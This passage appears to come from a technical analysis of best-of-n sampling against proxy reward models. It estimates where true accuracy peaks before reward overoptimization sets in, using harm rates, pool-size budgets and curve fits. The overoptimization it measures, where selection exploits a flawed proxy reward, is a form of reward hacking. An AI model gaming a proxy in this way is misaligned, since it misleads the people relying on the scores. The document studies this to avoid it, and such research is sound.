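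These harm rates apply when only one answer per question is graded. If all 512 stored answers were graded, the effective number at n = 256 would be about 12,000 instead of 25, and either rule would go wrong much less often.

Cautious rules miss some of the possible gain when the proxy is good. With the Skywork reward model, accuracy was higher at n = 256 than at n = 1 for all three language models, and no rule did harm in any run.

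| Language model | Always n = 256 | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Doubly robust, highest bound | Weighting, highest estimate | Weighting, highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 | 21.86 | 16.17 |
| Llama | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 | 13.95 | 8.86 |
| Qwen | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 | 2.57 | 0.38 |

*Gain in accuracy over n = 1, in points, with Skywork as the proxy.*

Choosing the size by the lower bound instead of the highest estimate lost 0.7 to 2.3 points with the doubly robust estimate. With weighting alone it lost 2.2 to 5.7 points, including most of Qwen's gain. The bound subtracts more at large n, where the standard errors are larger, so this method tends to pick sizes that are too small.

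Part of this loss looks avoidable. The bounds hold for all sizes together, so the guarantee covers any size with a positive bound. We could pick the one with the highest estimate and keep the same guarantee. Schweisthal and colleagues did not test this variant.

Picking n from a biased estimate with little noise sometimes works well, but nobody can tell from the predicted rewards alone when it will. On Llama with the weak proxy OASST, using only predicted rewards gained 0.33 points in every run, while the two rules that used graded answers and picked the n with the highest estimate did harm in 44 and 53 percent of runs. On Qwen, using only predicted rewards led to a harmful n every time. In a simulation where the best n was 8 and the predictions overrated the same poor responses as the proxy, it led to n = 256 and a loss of 0.38, while the rules that used true rewards gained at least 0.062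 of the 0.071 available.

### How precisely a pool locates the peak

Write t for log n, since a step from 10 to 20 matters about as much as one from 100 to 200. Near a smooth peak at t₀ the true curve is approximately

R(t) = R* − ½κ(t − t₀)²,

where κ (kappa) is the curvature. The estimated curve is the true one plus an error that also varies smoothly with t. Its top is where the two slopes cancel, so

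location error = error in the slope / κ.

The standard error of the slope is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving the error in the peak's location takes four times as many prompts.

Drawing fresh samples at every n locates the peak much less accurately than reusing one pool. The errors at different n are independent, so the estimated curve is jagged, and its highest point can be anywhere the true curve is below its peak by less than the noise. If each point has standard error s, the true curve has fallen by s at a distance of √(2s/κ) from the peak. Halving that distance requires cutting s to a quarter, which takes about sixteen times as many prompts.

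The reward lost by using the wrong n is ½κ times the squared location error, so with one pool per prompt the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/P. The toy curve of Khalaf and colleagues peaks at n = 12 or 13, and using n = 8 or n = 20 loses only about 5 percent of the peak reward. Using n = 6 or n = 25, about 50 percent farther from the peak on the log scale, loses 11 to 12 percent.

By the same algebra, if v is the variance of the slope error near the peak, the highest point of the estimated curve exceeds the true peak reward by v/(2κ) on average. The true reward at the chosen n is below the true peak by the same amount on average, so the estimate there is too high by an average of v/κ.

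It remains to find the slope's variance. With p = n/N and p′ = n′/N, two estimates from one pool have covariance Wpp′/(p + p′ − pp′), where W is again the within-prompt variance of a single run. Differentiating in log n and in log n′, and then setting the two sizes equal, gives the pool's part of the slope variance for one prompt:

2pW / (2 − p)³.

For n far below N this is about Wn/(4N). The prompts add a part of their own, G, the variance of the slopes of their true curves at this n. Averaging over P prompts gives a slope variance of

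v = (G + 2pW/(2 − p)³) / P.

### Dividing a fixed number of responses

Suppose we can afford T responses in total and must divide them into P pools of size N. For the height of the curve at a given n, the effective number of responses is 2N/n − 1 per prompt, so the variance is

(B + Wn/(2N − n)) / P = N(B + Wn/(2N − n)) / T.

A larger N reduces the pool noise but leaves fewer prompts. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives B = Wn²/(2N − n)², or

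N = n(1 + √(W/B)) / 2.

If W is less than B, the best choice is N = n, because the pool can't be smaller than n. Otherwise the pool should be somewhat larger than n, for example 1.5n if W is four times B and 2n if W is nine times B. A pool many times larger than n is therefore a poor use of a fixed budget unless prompts hardly differ.

For right-or-wrong rewards, a small pilot experiment is enough to set the ratio, because B and W sum to q(1 − q), where q is the overall success rate at that n. Given q, an estimate of either B or W gives the other. The n in the formula should be the largest size that matters, since the pool noise is smaller at every size below it.

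With a million responses, n = 1,000, and B = 1/12 and W = 1/6 as in Miller's example, the formula gives N = 1,207 responses for each of 828 prompts. But finding the peak depends on the slope, and much of B cancels in a slope. To account for this, suppose G = 0.01, so the slopes of individual prompts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 per unit of log n. Suppose also that the peak is at n = 1,000 and that halving or doubling n from there lowers the reward by 0.02. Then κ = 0.04/(log 2)², or 0.083.

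| Pool size N | Prompts P | Standard error of the height at n = 1,000 | Standard error of the slope | Standard error of the peak's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0158 | 0.0185 | No peak visible inside the pool |
| 1,207 | 828 | 0.0156 | 0.0148 | 18% of n |
| 2,000 | 500 | 0.0167 | 0.0109 | 13% of n |
| 4,000 | 250 | 0.0207 | 0.0101 | 12% of n |
| 8,000 | 125 | 0.0275 | 0.0114 | 14% of n |

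For estimating the peak's height, the best pool size is barely better than N = n. For locating the peak, the best size is about 3,400, or 3.4 times n, and anything from 2,000 to 8,000 is nearly as good. A pool that ends at the peak can't be used to locate it, because the reward declines only beyond that point. So a reasonable plan is to guess the largest n at which the peak could plausibly occur, draw about three or four times that many responses per prompt, and use the rest of the budget for more prompts.

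The table is more precise than most uses need. With 250 pools of 4,000, the expected loss from choosing the wrong n is 0.0006. With a tenth of the budget, there would be 25 prompts and a standard error of 38 percent in the position of the peak, but the expected loss would still be only 0.006. The estimated reward would exceed the actual reward by about 0.012. With so few prompts, I would worry more about whether they represent the real ones than about the position of the peak.

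The top 35 responses again carry nearly all the weight once n reaches an eighth of the pool size N, so grading only those responses in 250 pools of 4,000 takes 8,750 grades and covers every n from 500 up. If grades cost far more than responses, larger pools are also a poor choice because the number of grades needed per prompt at a given n grows with N/n.

### Fitting a curve instead of reading one

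Fitting a formula uses the whole curve to locate the peak, whereas reading the peak off the raw curve uses only the responses near its top. Gao and colleagues model the gain over n = 1 as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Dividing the gain by d gives a straight line in d, and fitting that line gives α and β. The peak is then at d = α/(2β).

The formula's coefficients depend largely on the part of the curve that is estimated precisely, and the formula can place a peak beyond the largest n in the pool. The advance prediction from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 is good evidence for it in that setting. The coefficients also change smoothly with the size of the proxy, so we could interpolate the peak for a proxy size we have not tested. They vary less cleanly with the amount of training data.

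Converting d back to n magnifies errors. A peak at d = 2 means n = 147, but an estimate of d that is 10 percent too low gives n = 68, and one that is 10 percent too high gives n = 343. Either choice loses only 1 percent of the gain, because the parabola is flat near its top.

The main danger is a formula with the wrong shape, because more data can't correct it and the fit can be very wrong even without noise. Suppose we use ordinary least squares to fit the parabola to exact values of the toy curve that peaks at n = 12 or 13, taken at n = 2, 4, 8, …, 128. The fitted peak is at n = 7, where the reward is 8 percent below the true peak. If we fit only up to n = 16, the fitted peak moves to d = 10.8, an n with more than 50 digits, even though the true peak lies within the data. Khalaf and colleagues chose that curve for its simple algebra, so it isn't evidence of how often real curves look like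 this.

A good fit is only weak evidence for the formula, because neighbouring points on the raw curve share nearly all their responses and will lie close to some smooth curve whatever the truth is. A better check is to refit the formula in each bootstrap sample of whole prompts and compare the spread of its peaks with the peaks of the raw curves. Where the raw curve clearly turns at an n below about a tenth of the pool size, at least 19 responses per prompt determine the estimate, and the raw peak is more reliable than the formula's. When n is close to the pool size, the formula may be the only usable guide, but its estimate of the peak depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

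Aouad and colleagues offer a rough guess at the peak that needs no true rewards. In their theory, the KL divergence should grow with log(pM), and pushing it further risks overoptimization. Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p (not the n/N above) is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With M = 300,000, a divergence of log(pM) corresponds to n of about 815,000 if p = 1, and about 815 if p = 1/1,000. Nobody measures p, so this can't locate a peak, but it suggests that a proxy trained on more data needs a larger pool to show one.

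Using one model's peak for another is also risky. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, but those models came from the same family and had the same training. When Schweisthal and colleagues tested three models with OASST as the common proxy, the best n was 1 for Qwen and higher for the other two.

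### One peak for many prompts

The peak of the average curve is the best single n for the whole set of prompts, but it need not be the best n for any individual prompt.

Suppose the proxy is a pass-or-fail check. On half of the prompts, half of the responses pass, and 80 percent of those that pass are right, compared with 20 percent of those that fail. On the other half of the prompts, only 5 percent of the responses pass, and all of those are wrong, while 80 percent of those that fail are right.

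| n | First kind of prompt | Second kind of prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.630 |
| 2 | 0.650 | 0.722 | 0.686 |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.652 | 0.707 |
| 8 | 0.798 | 0.531 | 0.664 |
| 16 | 0.800 | 0.352 | 0.576 |

The average peaks at n = 4, but no individual prompt does. The first kind of prompt always gains from a larger n, and the second kind always loses. Using a large n for the first kind and n = 1 for the second would give an average of 0.78 instead of 0.71. Changing the mix of the two kinds moves the average peak even if the model and the proxy stay the same, so prompts for the experiment should resemble those the system will receive.

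Finding a separate peak for every prompt is not practical. In the budget example, the estimated peak of a single prompt's curve has a standard error of 1.5 in log n, or a factor of 4.5 in n, with one pool of 4,000 responses. Matching the precision we get from 250 prompts would take about 400,000 responses to that prompt. It would also be unnecessary, because once we have true rewards for a prompt's whole pool, we can return its best response.

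Using a different n for different prompts is useful only if we can predict the right n for new prompts, for example from their topic. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest learning prompt-specific sizes from their per-prompt estimates, but leave this to future work. A simple start is to draw separate average curves for a few groups chosen in advance, such as code and essays. With two equal groups, each curve uses half the prompts, so the error in locating its peak is about 1.4 times as large. Splitting helps only when the groups' peaks are further apart than that error.
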